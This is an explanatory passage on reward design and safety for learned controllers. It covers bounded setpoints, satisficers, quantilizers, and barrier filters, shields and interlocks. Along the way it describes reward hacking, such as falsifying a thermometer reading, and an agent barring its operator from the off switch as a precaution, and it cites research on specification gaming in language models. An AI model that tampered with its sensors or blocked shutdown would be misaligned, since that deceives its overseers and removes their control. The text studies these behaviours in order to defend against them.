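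Average speed is an open-ended objective, and giving less insulin always lowers the insulin bill. A target speed might not have stopped the policy from blocking ramps, because while traffic is slower than the target, blocking a ramp still brings the average closer to it. In the earlier glucose experiment, health was the proxy instead and the true reward included the cost of treatment, so pursuing healthy glucose levels more thoroughly could lower the true reward by using more insulin.

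The traffic case fits Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking, which compares a trained policy with a reference policy, or *base policy*. Here the base policy is a model of typical human driving. Under that policy, average speed correlates with the true reward because faster traffic shortens commutes. The correlation breaks down when the trained policy reaches situations that human drivers almost never create.

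They prove a limit on how far this can go wrong. Let r be the correlation, and measure each reward's gain over the base policy in units of its ordinary variation (its standard deviation under that policy). Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and commands. Suppose a new tank controller improves the proxy by 1 unit, and r = 0.8. If the new controller spends all its time in conditions where the old PID controller spent half its time, in the same proportions, χ² is 1, and the true reward improves by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 units. If the old controller spent only a fifth of its time in those conditions, χ² is 4 and the formula gives −0.25, so it no longer guarantees an improvement.

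This suggests penalising the policy for moving into unfamiliar conditions. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty on unfamiliar commands | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
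| Proxy, with a penalty on unfamiliar states and commands | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the glucose simulator, penalising only unfamiliar commands did not improve on the base policy. A policy could give only slightly less insulin at each step and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The same problem occurs in the tank, where lowering the heater command from 40 to 30 makes the water only one degree colder after a minute but ten degrees colder in the end. Penalising unfamiliar states detects this slow drift.

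For each method, the table reports results at the best of several penalty strengths, judged by the true reward. A plant engineer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength another way, perhaps by using the theorem if the correlation is known. The method also assumes a decent base policy. Many plants already have one in their PID controller, but staying close to it limits how much a new controller can improve on it.

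### Language models with a target to hold

Researchers including Roland Pihlakas favour bounded goals by analogy with living organisms. Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö proposed a set of grid games with homeostatic and other bounded objectives as benchmarks for AI safety. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) applies the idea to language models and removes the grid. At each step, the model reads a few numbers and chooses an action.

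In four kinds of test, the models had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, hold one quantity near its target, hold several quantities near their targets, or balance objectives that have no upper limit but give diminishing returns. In the tests with targets, the simulation occasionally pushed a quantity off target, so the model had to keep correcting it. After every step, the model saw its reward in text, and the reward fell if the quantity was too high or too low.

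The models often performed well for many steps and clearly understood the objectives. Then some began to ignore the targets and keep increasing a quantity, or to maximise one objective and neglect the others. Some began to oscillate, copying their own earlier actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that this was more than a loss of context, because the failures followed regular patterns that resembled uncontrolled maximisation. The failures also began well before the text reached the maximum length the models can process at once.

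*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an earlier account of the work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, presents the tests as a check on whether the dangers of unbounded maximisation, usually discussed for reinforcement learning, also apply to language models. The tests give only indirect evidence about plant controllers. The models read their rewards but were not trained on them, so they may have been continuing a pattern in the text instead of optimising anything. Training a network for millions of steps on −|T − 60| reinforces staying at 60 °C much more directly. The tests are more relevant to an operator who asks a language model to run a plant and describes the setpoint in words. The first version of the paper dates from September 2025, and newer models may hold a target for longer.

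### Comparing a setpoint with an open-ended objective

A fair comparison would keep the plant and the learning algorithm the same and change only the objective. Metoyer did something close to this in DoorKey. One reward gave a fixed amount for every pick-up or door event, however often it happened. With normalisation off, all 20 agents trained on it looped, making about 297 pick-ups an episode and collecting 77 points in a game whose task gives at most 1. None of the 100 agents trained on the capped reward looped with normalisation off, but many did with it on, so the bounded reward's large advantage depends on that setting.

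The heated tank would suit a more direct test. Two controllers would have the same heater and the same cut-off at 80 °C, and each could add up to 30 degrees to the thermometer's reading. The first would train on −|reading − 60| and the second on the reading itself, with both rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A separate thermometer, which neither the policy nor the reward could use, would record the true temperature. Engineers would compare each controller with the best policy for its objective that doesn't alter the reading, which holds the water at 60 °C for the first and 80 °C for the second.

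For the open-ended objective, the clear prediction is that the controller will learn to add 30 degrees to the reading, because this always raises the score. The setpoint case is less clear. A false reading helps the controller while the water is warming up but makes no difference to the score afterwards, because water at 30 °C with 30 degrees added scores exactly as well as water at 60 °C with nothing added. Theory can't be used to predict which of the two the training will settle on, and Metoyer's agents are a reason not to assume that it will be the one with the true reading.

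The test should also include a worn heater that can warm the water only to 40 °C. The setpoint controller would then appear 20 degrees closer to its target if it falsified the reading, so its advantage over the open-ended controller should mostly disappear. If it did not, the argument that a bounded target helps only when the controller can reach it would need revising.

Twenty runs of each kind would be too few to show that tampering is rare. Even if none of the 20 tampered, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. With 100 clean runs, that upper limit would fall to about 4%. The whole series should be run with and without normalisation, since that option alone determined whether Metoyer's agents looped. It should also include larger networks and longer training, because a small controller may leave the thermometer alone only because it has not yet learned what the offset does.

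## Would a more capable agent stop once the target is met?

Suppose the tank's owner replaces the small heater controller with a general agent that can plan ahead, order parts, hire contractors and change who has access to the building. Its instruction is still to hold the water at 60 °C. The agent may still have more to do once the water is at exactly 60 °C, even though no other temperature would score better.

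### The paperclip argument

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a more capable agent might keep going after it meets its target. In one example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Even an AI told to make exactly one million might not stop there, because it can never be completely certain that it has made them. It may have miscounted or have false memories. If it maximises its expected score and checking carries no penalty, checking again is always better than stopping, and so is building more equipment to check with.

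Suppose the tank's agent earns 1 point if the water stays at 60 °C for a year and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that it already estimates its chance of success at 99%.

| Precaution added | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | – |
| Backup power | 99.5% | 0.005 points |
| Spare heaters | 99.8% | 0.003 points |
| Barring the operator from the off switch | 99.9% | 0.001 points |

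The bounded target limits the incentive, because all possible precautions together can add at most 0.01 points. But a maximiser pursues any gain, however small, so after these three steps it would still try to reduce the remaining 0.1% chance of failure.

The table includes the operator because they might switch off the heater, which is another possible cause of cold water. Bostrom (2012) uses the term *instrumental convergence* for the general idea that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue similar intermediate ones. The tank could have any setpoint from 20 to 120 °C, but only 20 °C is achievable with the heater off, so an agent with any other setpoint has a reason to keep the power on.

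*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) develops this kind of counting argument mathematically. Options that keep more outcomes open suit more goals. The analysis includes agents that don't strictly maximise, such as one that picks the best of a few randomly drawn options. The result concerns most goals, so it doesn't settle what an agent with one particular setpoint would do.

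### What the argument needs

Bostrom's conclusion depends on four conditions, which a frozen controller for a single valve mostly fails to meet.

| Condition | Frozen valve controller | General agent running a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that make success more certain | can only set the valve opening | can buy equipment, hire people and change access |
| A long horizon | with γ = 0.99 per minute, training gave rewards eight hours ahead less than 1% of full weight | may cover months or years |
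| Planning | converts readings to commands by a fixed formula | compares plans by their predicted results |
| No cost of acting | often trained with a penalty on changes of command | has none if the instruction only gives a setpoint |

The value of preventing a power failure depends heavily on the agent's horizon. Suppose the reward is 1 − |T − 60|/60 per minute and there is a 1% chance each year that the power fails permanently. Over one year without discounting, that risk lowers the expected reward by about 1,750 points. The agent could run the tank a full degree off its setpoint for ten weeks to remove the risk and still come out about even. With γ = 0.99, the same risk lowers the expected reward by only about 0.00013 points, less than a tenth of what the agent loses in a single minute at an error of 0.1 °C. Even a trivial disturbance to the tank would then outweigh the benefit of backup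 power.

A deadline can also help. If the order is for a million paperclips by midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can affect whether it succeeded. An agent holding a setpoint has no deadline, but if it dismantles the plant to check the last hour's temperature, it risks missing the setpoint in the next hour.

Drastic precautions carry their own risks. Suppose barring the operator removes a 0.1% risk but has a 1% chance of provoking the owner into cutting the power. The agent's chance of success then falls from 99.8% to about 98.9%, so it does better by leaving the switch alone. A bounded target helps because the agent can gain very little from the precaution and could lose almost everything. An agent whose reward had no upper limit might accept the same 1% risk for a much larger gain.

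In Forethought's June 2026 report *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill apply similar reasoning to AI systems in general. They propose training AIs to value extra resources less the more they have, so that an AI would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100. If such an AI turned out to have bad goals, it would often prefer a small, reliable payment to a rebellion that might fail. They accept that this stops working for an AI that is nearly certain to succeed. Training is also a problem, because developers can only afford to train on small stakes, but the caution has to carry over to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* investigates this problem.

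### Agents that settle for enough

Another idea is to build a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any option whose expected score reaches a threshold instead of maximising the score. Stuart Armstrong raised an early objection in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A maximiser's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's. So if a satisficer can rewrite itself and its own plan is complicated, the easiest way to reach the threshold may be to become a maximiser and find a plan that way.

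Readers replied that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to become a maximiser, but one of them gave an example of a satisficer that does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected total to 9. She therefore reaches her threshold only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

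Another reader answered that Sally could avoid rewriting herself by committing to a complete strategy in advance. She would then act like a maximiser in this game, but she could still use her original rule to choose among strategies in games where several reach the threshold.

The discussion also showed that "enough" is ambiguous. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it passes a threshold of 9. If the agent instead caps each outcome's value at 9 before averaging, the same gamble is worth 0.000009 and falls far short of the threshold. The second version seems closer to what people mean by being satisfied. Armstrong replied that it is a maximiser with a bounded score, and he and his critic agreed that the rest of their dispute was about words. The setpoint reward −|T − 60| is a bounded score of this kind, so Bostrom's endless checking is a more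 relevant worry for a tank than Armstrong's self-rewriting.

Armstrong later decided that satisficers had a worse problem, because a threshold doesn't determine which passing option the agent chooses. Suppose the requirement is to keep the water between 59 and 61 °C for 95% of the year. The agent could meet it by running the heater normally, or by doing that while also buying a hundred spares and changing the locks. The requirement gives no reason to prefer either option.

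One answer is that a satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, as people often do. Its behavior then depends on its search order, which is hard to predict from the goal alone. Others would penalize time and effort so that the agent does only what is necessary. Armstrong concluded that designers must deliberately build any such preference for minimal effort or impact into the agent.

### Quantilizers

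Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* settles the choice among acceptable options by drawing one at random from a trusted source. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute where she worked, summarises the proposal. It starts from a base distribution D, which gives the probability that, say, a human operator would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of D's probability, and samples from what is left:

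Q(a) = D(a)/q if action a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

An action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains. No action is more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D. If an action does harm and nothing else offsets it, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from following D, or ten times for q = 0.1.

Suppose the tank's owner has records of 100 shifts, each showing a complete way of running the tank. Their proxy scores range from 1 to 100. The top shift scored 100 because the operator had moved the thermometer next to the heater, and the owner actually lost 500 points as a result. The other 99 scores are accurate.

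| q | Chance of copying the bad shift | Average proxy score | Average after subtracting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate everyone) | 1% | 50.5 | 45.5 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 85.5 | 68.8 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 95.5 | 45.5 |
| 0.01 (take the best) | 100% | 100 | −400 |

As q gets smaller, the proxy score keeps improving, but the true result improves at first, then declines and finally collapses. An engineer who saw only the proxy would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns about this problem and also raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from.

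One reply to Armstrong's first objection, based on Taylor's design, is that a quantilizer will rarely hand its job to a maximiser if the people behind D would almost never do so. This depends on who those people are. Plant engineers sometimes install optimisation software, so a distribution based on their work might not give that a low probability. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too.

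Quantilizing also gives weaker protection when the agent makes repeated decisions. In the table, the agent made one choice for the whole shift. If it instead quantilized the heater command every minute with q = 0.1, each minute of full power could be ten times as likely as under the operators. Four such minutes in a row, enough to take the water from 60 °C past its safe limit, could be 10,000 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions with an algorithm that runs in manageable time, but it assumes that the costs are independent.

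Everitt and colleagues studied a version for faulty reward sensors. Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above some threshold and stays there. It does well when corrupt states are a small share of the total. This method is harder to use when the acceptable range around a setpoint is narrow. Suppose the tank's range is divided into whole degrees, and the thermometer wrongly shows 60 °C when the water is at 20 °C. If the agent accepts readings from 59 to 61 °C, it picks from three states with correct readings and one corrupt state, so it has a 25% chance of leaving the water at 20 °C. Accepting 50 to 70 °C cuts that chance to about 5%, but the water may then be ten degrees off target.

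Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary learning algorithm taught it to lean until it fell over. In the others, a car earned reward for being far to the right, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people doing the tasks, and did better on the true objective than the ordinary algorithm in all three. Compared with plain imitation of the recordings, quantilizing was clearly better only in the hopping task at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the car and pinball tasks.

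Carey also showed that the guarantee depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. The guarantee is the best available when the proxy can greatly overestimate a policy but can't underestimate it by more than a fixed amount. When overestimates are limited but underestimates aren't, imitation or straightforward optimisation has a better guarantee.

### Aiming for a range

A quantilizer still ranks actions by proxy score, treating higher scores as better. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. They give the agent an *aspiration*, a range in which the expected total of some measured quantity should fall. An aspiration can cover several quantities at once, such as temperature, energy and cost, and the agent never merges them into one score.

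With a single quantity the method works roughly as follows. The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each state and after each action. It then picks a candidate action fairly freely. If that action can't meet the aspiration by itself, the agent mixes it with one that errs in the other direction. Suppose the tank should end an hour at an expected 60 °C, and the candidate would leave it at 56 °C while a second action would leave it at 68 °C. Taking the candidate with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3 gives

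(2/3 × 56) + (1/3 × 68) = 60

After acting, the agent works out what it must now aim for from the new state, so that the expected total stays in range.

This avoids some of the problems with satisficers. If the range extends to the highest achievable total, the agent starts as a satisficer, but its later targets can fall below the maximum, so it maximises in fewer situations. Dima and colleagues suggest using the freedom in choosing candidates to favour actions that resemble a trusted default policy, or that avoid states from which a malfunctioning agent could cause great disorder. They advise against strictly minimising any of these safety measures, because that would make it a new objective to game. The measures are heuristics, and there is no proof that they make an agent safe.

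The main proof guarantees only that the aspiration is met on average. If the water ends half of the runs at 20 °C and half at 100 °C, it averages 60 °C, but it never ends at the setpoint and is past the safe limit in half of the runs. The designer can rule this out by adding another quantity, such as the probability of passing 80 °C, and limiting it to 1%, but this requires knowing in advance which outcomes to exclude. The proof also assumes a finite model with known probabilities in which no state recurs. A tank constantly returns to 60 °C, so its model would have to include time in the state and stop at a fixed end. Preliminary experiments with learned estimates for a single quantity suggest that known probabilities may not be essential in practice.

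### Short horizons and a price on acting

The simplest proposal is to keep the maximiser but give it less to gain. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, says that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve, among other factors, make long-term investment in infrastructure less worthwhile.

A short horizon makes precautions less valuable but not worthless, so preventing them also requires a penalty larger than their gain. If the agent lost 0.002 points for each precaution in the tank's first table, it would still add backup power and spare heaters, but it would no longer bar the operator. But if there were a 5% chance that the operator would switch off the tank for maintenance, barring the operator would gain about 0.05 points, and the penalty would be far too small to prevent it.

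Penalizing energy use or spending wouldn't fix this, because changing a lock takes very little of either. The designer has to penalize the interference itself, which means specifying what counts as interference. A short horizon also causes problems in ordinary operation. With γ = 0.99, damage that appears a day later counts for less than a millionth of its real size, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid slow wear on the heater.

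### Bounded goals or limited reach?

Today's setpoint controllers don't hoard spare parts or lock out their operators, but the bounded target can't be the main reason, because the same controller wouldn't do these things with an open-ended reward either. If the tank's reward were the temperature itself, the frozen policy would run the heater at full power, but it couldn't order another heater. It can't act on anything except the heater, and once it is running it can't plan how to gain more control.

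The target explains how the controller behaves within the range of what it can control, including whether it holds the setpoint or overheats the water. The objective also matters a great deal for a learned tokamak controller, which can command enough voltage to lose the plasma. A bounded target would still be somewhat useful to the owner of a general agent, because even modest drawbacks and risks of further action can outweigh the small gains that remain near the target.

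More capable agents may exploit loopholes more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open language models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, by between 32% and 170%. Common countermeasures applied when the models were in use didn't eliminate it. Language models doing assigned tasks differ from an agent running a plant, but they resemble one more closely than a valve controller does.

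Separating the two explanations would require keeping a bounded reward fixed while giving the agent more actions. Metoyer's grid games did this on a very small scale, and agents that usually finished the task almost never did so once they could also reset their needs. Resetting needs tampered with the reward rather than making success more certain, so the result doesn't directly test Bostrom's argument. But it suggests that the good record of controllers with one or two commands is weak evidence of how an agent with the same setpoint and many more commands would behave.

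## How are safe limits enforced whatever the reward says?

A frozen heater controller can't lock out its operator, but it can still overheat the water. A setpoint reward contains no limit at 80 °C. Designers can add a penalty to the reward for crossing that limit, cap how often the policy may cross it, or add a separate component that overrides the policy's commands.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose the tank's controller earns one point per degree each minute, minus a penalty for every minute above 80 °C. Holding the water at 80 °C earns 80 points a minute. Full power takes the water towards 120 °C, which earns 120 points a minute minus the penalty. With a penalty of 30, overheating earns 10 points a minute more than staying at 80 °C, and with a penalty of 50 it earns 10 fewer. The policy crosses the limit whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty. As with the penalty for ending a run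 early, the designer has to know the most reward a violation could gain, and revise the penalty if someone later adds a bonus for hot water.

A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the limit separate from the reward by counting violations as a second quantity, called the cost. The solution is the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is at most d, a cap the designer sets. Training finds the penalty per violation that keeps the policy within this cap.

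The usual method trains the policy on reward − λ × cost. The price λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the algorithm adjusts it as training goes on:

new λ = λ + η(measured cost − d), but never below 0

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty weight rises while the policy breaks the limit more often than allowed and falls when it does so less often.

For example, suppose a disturbance briefly warms the tank by up to 10 degrees once a day, and small disturbances are more common than large ones. A policy that holds the water at s degrees, between 70 and 80, has a chance of ((s − 70)/10)² of passing 80 °C that day and earns one point a day for each degree. With a penalty of λ points per violation, the best temperature is 70 + 50/λ, and the chance of a violation is 25/λ². The table is for a cap of 1% a day, η = 100, and a policy that adapts fully after each adjustment.

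| Stage | Price λ | Temperature held | Chance of a violation each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 75.0 °C | 25% |
| After one adjustment | 34 | 71.5 °C | 2.2% |
| After two adjustments | 35.2 | 71.4 °C | 2.0% |
| Eventually | 50 | 71.0 °C | 1% |

In practice, the policy and the penalty weight for breaking a limit change at the same time during training, so the weight can overshoot. Some versions use a PID rule to steady it.

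The final policy meets its cap exactly, but the water still exceeds 80 °C at least once in about 97% of years. The cap applies to an average, so it allows any single violation if such violations are rare enough. A cap on minutes also treats ten minutes at 110 °C the same as ten separate minutes at 81 °C. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to constrained Markov decision processes for this reason when one failure would be catastrophic. Lowering the cap to zero doesn't solve the problem in the tank, because 25/λ² stays above zero for every finite λ.

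Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tested penalties and zero caps on two simulated tasks that give the policy an incentive to break a limit. A vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 m to each side while staying within 1.8 m of the lane's centre. A quadrotor had to stay below a 3 m ceiling while flying a vertical loop that rose half a metre above it. Both paths leave the safe region, so a safe policy can't reach zero error. The study trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test episodes per training run.

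| Method | Vehicle, sideways error | Vehicle, safe episodes | Quadrotor, position error | Quadrotor, safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Lagrange multiplier, zero cap | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation, zero cap | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

The crude large penalty was the safest of the four, though it doubled the vehicle's error and the quadrotor still occasionally exceeded the ceiling, by up to 4 mm. The two methods with a zero cap often broke the limit. For each, at least one of the ten trained policies had no safe episodes.

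### A filter on each command

A safety filter sits between the policy and the plant and changes any command that would lead past the limit. One common kind uses a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive inside the safe region, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the tank, h = 80 − T, the number of degrees left. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the rule for a controller that acts in steps:

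h(next) ≥ ρ × h(now)

where ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.75, the tank has to keep at least 75% of its margin each minute.

At 76 °C the margin is 4 degrees. At least 3 must remain, so the next temperature may be at most 77 °C. If the policy commands 100, the water would reach

76 + 0.1(20 + 100 − 76) = 80.4 °C

A command of 66 would bring the next temperature to 77, so the filter cuts the proposed command from 100 to 66. It would pass a command of 40 unchanged. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this step as a projection, meaning the filter picks the allowed command closest to the proposed one.

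The same calculation at any temperature gives a highest allowed command of

180 − 1.5T

Below 53.3 °C this is more than 100, so the filter does nothing. At the setpoint it allows 90. The filter does not change the best policy from a cold start, including its burst of full power. If a faulty policy outputs full power indefinitely from 60 °C, the water is at 65, 68.8 and 71.6 °C after one, two and three minutes, and approaches 80 °C without reaching it.

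At exactly 80 °C the highest allowed command is 60, which holds the water at that temperature. Temperatures up to 80 °C are therefore an invariant set, meaning that water that starts in that range stays in it whatever the policy commands. The value of ρ sets how early the filter acts. With ρ = 0 it would allow 96 at 76 °C and let the water reach the limit in one minute. With ρ = 1 it would forbid any loss of margin, so a cold tank could never warm up.

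The rule fails if the plant can reach a state where no allowed command exists. Suppose the tank's commands took effect a minute late. If the water was at 76 °C with a command of 100 already pending, it would reach 80.4 °C whatever the filter did next. The filter would have to treat the pending command as part of the plant's state and step in a minute earlier.

The filter also needs an accurate model and temperature reading. If the room warms to 30 °C but the filter's model still uses 20 °C, a policy that outputs full power brings the controlled temperature to 84 °C. If instead the thermometer reads 5 °C low, the controlled temperature settles at 83 °C.

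### Backup controllers and interlocks

Shielding replaces a dangerous command instead of trimming it. Before each step, the shield predicts where the proposed command would take the plant and checks whether a trusted backup controller could still bring it to safety from there. If it could, the command goes through; otherwise, the backup takes over.

For the tank, the backup could switch the heater off. At 76 °C, the shield would accept a command of 90, which gives 79.4 °C, because the backup could then cool the water. It would reject a command of 100, and the backup would cool the water to 70.4 °C. The shield intervenes later and more abruptly than the barrier filter. Under a policy that always commands full power, the heater would keep switching between full power and off. Yun and colleagues' shielded vehicle broke its lane limit in 2.2% of episodes, apparently because of similar switching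 near the boundary.

If the backup controller can recover from only a few states, the shield has to reject many of the policy's harmless commands. Yun and colleagues therefore trained the backup by reinforcement learning, with a reward for quickly reaching a small, certified safe region where a simple linear controller takes over. Only this region needs a certificate in advance, because the method simulates the learned backup at every step and relies on it only where the simulation succeeds. The method then passes on the policy's command with the smallest change that keeps a recovery available, so it combines a barrier filter with a backup controller.

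| Method | Vehicle, sideways error | Vehicle, safe episodes | Quadrotor, position error | Quadrotor, safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Shield with a learned backup | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Combined method, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Combined method, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

The learned backup could rescue the quadrotor from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, and the difference was largest just below the ceiling. The barrier filter did badly on the quadrotor partly because its rule could restrict only the thrust, not the rotation commands. All these results come from simulators that used the same equations as the filters, so they don't measure how the filters perform when their model is wrong.

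An *interlock*, a separate device that shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a trip point, is simpler than either. The tank's interlock could be a thermostat with its own sensor and a relay in the heater's power supply. It needs no model of the policy and very little modelling of the plant, but the trip point has to allow for heat that arrives before the device acts. A thermostat that reacts at once could trip at 79 °C, but one that checks once a minute would have to trip at about 75.5 °C, because the heater at full power can warm the water from there to 80 °C before the next check.

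| Protection | Response at 76 °C to a command of 100 | What it must know about the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | cuts it to 66 | the state, the effect of each command, and that an allowed command always exists |
| Shield | switches the heater off | how the plant behaves under the backup, and a region where the backup keeps it safe |
| Interlock tripping at 79 °C | lets it through, then cuts the power at 79 °C | one measurement, how fast it can change, and that shutting down is safe |

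The interlock is useful because it is independent. With its own sensor, wiring and power switch, it still works when the policy, the filter or the computer running them fails. If it shares a thermometer with the filter, a fault in that thermometer disables both. Each trip interrupts production, so engineers usually want the controller or filter to act first.

### Correcting a policy on a polymerisation reactor

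Cutting the heater's power makes the tank safe, but some plants produce their own heat. In the simulated reactor of *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, a chemical called an initiator starts a reaction that turns small molecules into polymer and releases heat. Heat speeds up the reaction, so above about 365 K it can run away. The setpoints, 350 and 355 K, are only 10 to 15 degrees below that. Every half hour, the policy changes the initiator feed and the temperature of the cooling jacket.

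The team trained policies only on records from conventional controllers, with 100 simulated runs of 100 hours for each of three tasks: starting up, and changing to a different product in each direction. The reward for each step is the amount by which the combined error in polymer concentration and temperature shrank, plus a bonus near the setpoints. When both errors are small enough, the bonus is

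10 × (1 − the larger of: concentration error/2, temperature error/1)

with the concentration error in kg/m³ and the temperature error in kelvin. A runaway scores −1,000 instead. With the discount factor of 0.9, perfect control for ever earns at most 100 points in bonuses, so the price is high. But the paper's text and formula disagree about when it applies. The text gives a reactor temperature below −50 °C, while the formula gives a temperature error below −50. If the error is the setpoint minus the actual value, the formula charges the penalty only above 400 K, long after the runaway has begun.

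The correction works on the finished policy. A second network learns to predict the tracking error that will follow from a given state and command. Its structure makes the prediction convex in the command, so for each state the predicted error forms a single valley without false bottoms. During operation, the method moves each proposed command a step down the slope:

corrected command = proposed command − step size × slope of the predicted error

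The table gives average scores, on a scale where the worst conventional run for each task gets 0 and the best gets 100. The imitating policy copies the records. The other policy uses implicit Q-learning, which uses the records to learn which commands led to higher returns.

| Controller | Start-up | Change down | Change up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional runs | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
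| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction greatly improved the weak policy. It hardly changed the strong policy's average score but raised its worst start-up score from 72.7 to 81.1. The convex network's error predictions were off by 2.20 on average, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network, but its corrections were steadier.

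The paper calls this correction a safety layer, but it lowers predicted tracking error and contains no temperature limit. Better tracking usually keeps the reactor away from a runaway because the setpoint is safe. It can also have the opposite effect, since the corrected imitating policy reached its setpoint faster but overshot at first. If someone mistyped the tank's setpoint as 90 °C, a correction of this kind would push the water towards 90, whereas the barrier filter would still keep it below 80. The paper reports that the corrected imitating policy stayed within safe bounds when changing up, but the temperature setpoint falls in that task, so it is a weak test of protection against a runaway.

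### What a policy learns behind a filter

A filter that is active during training also changes what the policy learns. With the filter on, commands of 66 and 100 both take the tank from 76 °C to 77 °C. If the reward depends only on temperature, training favors neither command. The policy may learn to output 100, which is harmless only while the filter is on.

Yang and colleagues measured this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 random layouts in which it succeeded.

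| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety term in the reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A policy trained with a safety filter did worse, once the filter was removed, than a policy trained without any protection. Adding a safety term to the reward largely fixed this. The term penalises commands that break the barrier rule, and it penalises the distance between the proposed command and the corrected one. In the tank example, it would penalise the policy for commanding 100 when the filter allows only 66.

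Yang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained in both ways can run without a filter, and they used one to walk a real humanoid robot around obstacles and up stairs. Their results suggest more caution for a plant. Without the filter, the policy still failed in about 7% of layouts, and nearly all of its advantage over an unprotected policy came from the safety term, which is a penalty that the policy can trade off against other rewards.

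Yun and colleagues found a more extreme dependence on the filter. When they switched off the filter on their best quadrotor policy, the quadrotor broke through the ceiling in all 1,000 test flights, by about half a metre on average. When they added the filter to a policy trained without one, every flight was safe, but the policy trained through the filter had errors 41–45% lower. They compared only one trained policy of each kind, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

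In theory, a filter need not reduce performance. Oh and colleagues prove that if a filter blocks a command only when it would make a later failure unavoidable, training through the filter can reach the same long-run return as the best policy that never fails. The result requires the same filter to stay on in operation. The tank's 75% rule is stricter, since it would also cut a command of 90 at 76 °C, even though that command would raise the temperature only to 79.4 °C.

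Their experiments with a simulated car support the theorem. A filter that forecast whether the car could still stop safely allowed no violations during training, and the final policies scored at least as well as unfiltered ones. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred in training without a filter.

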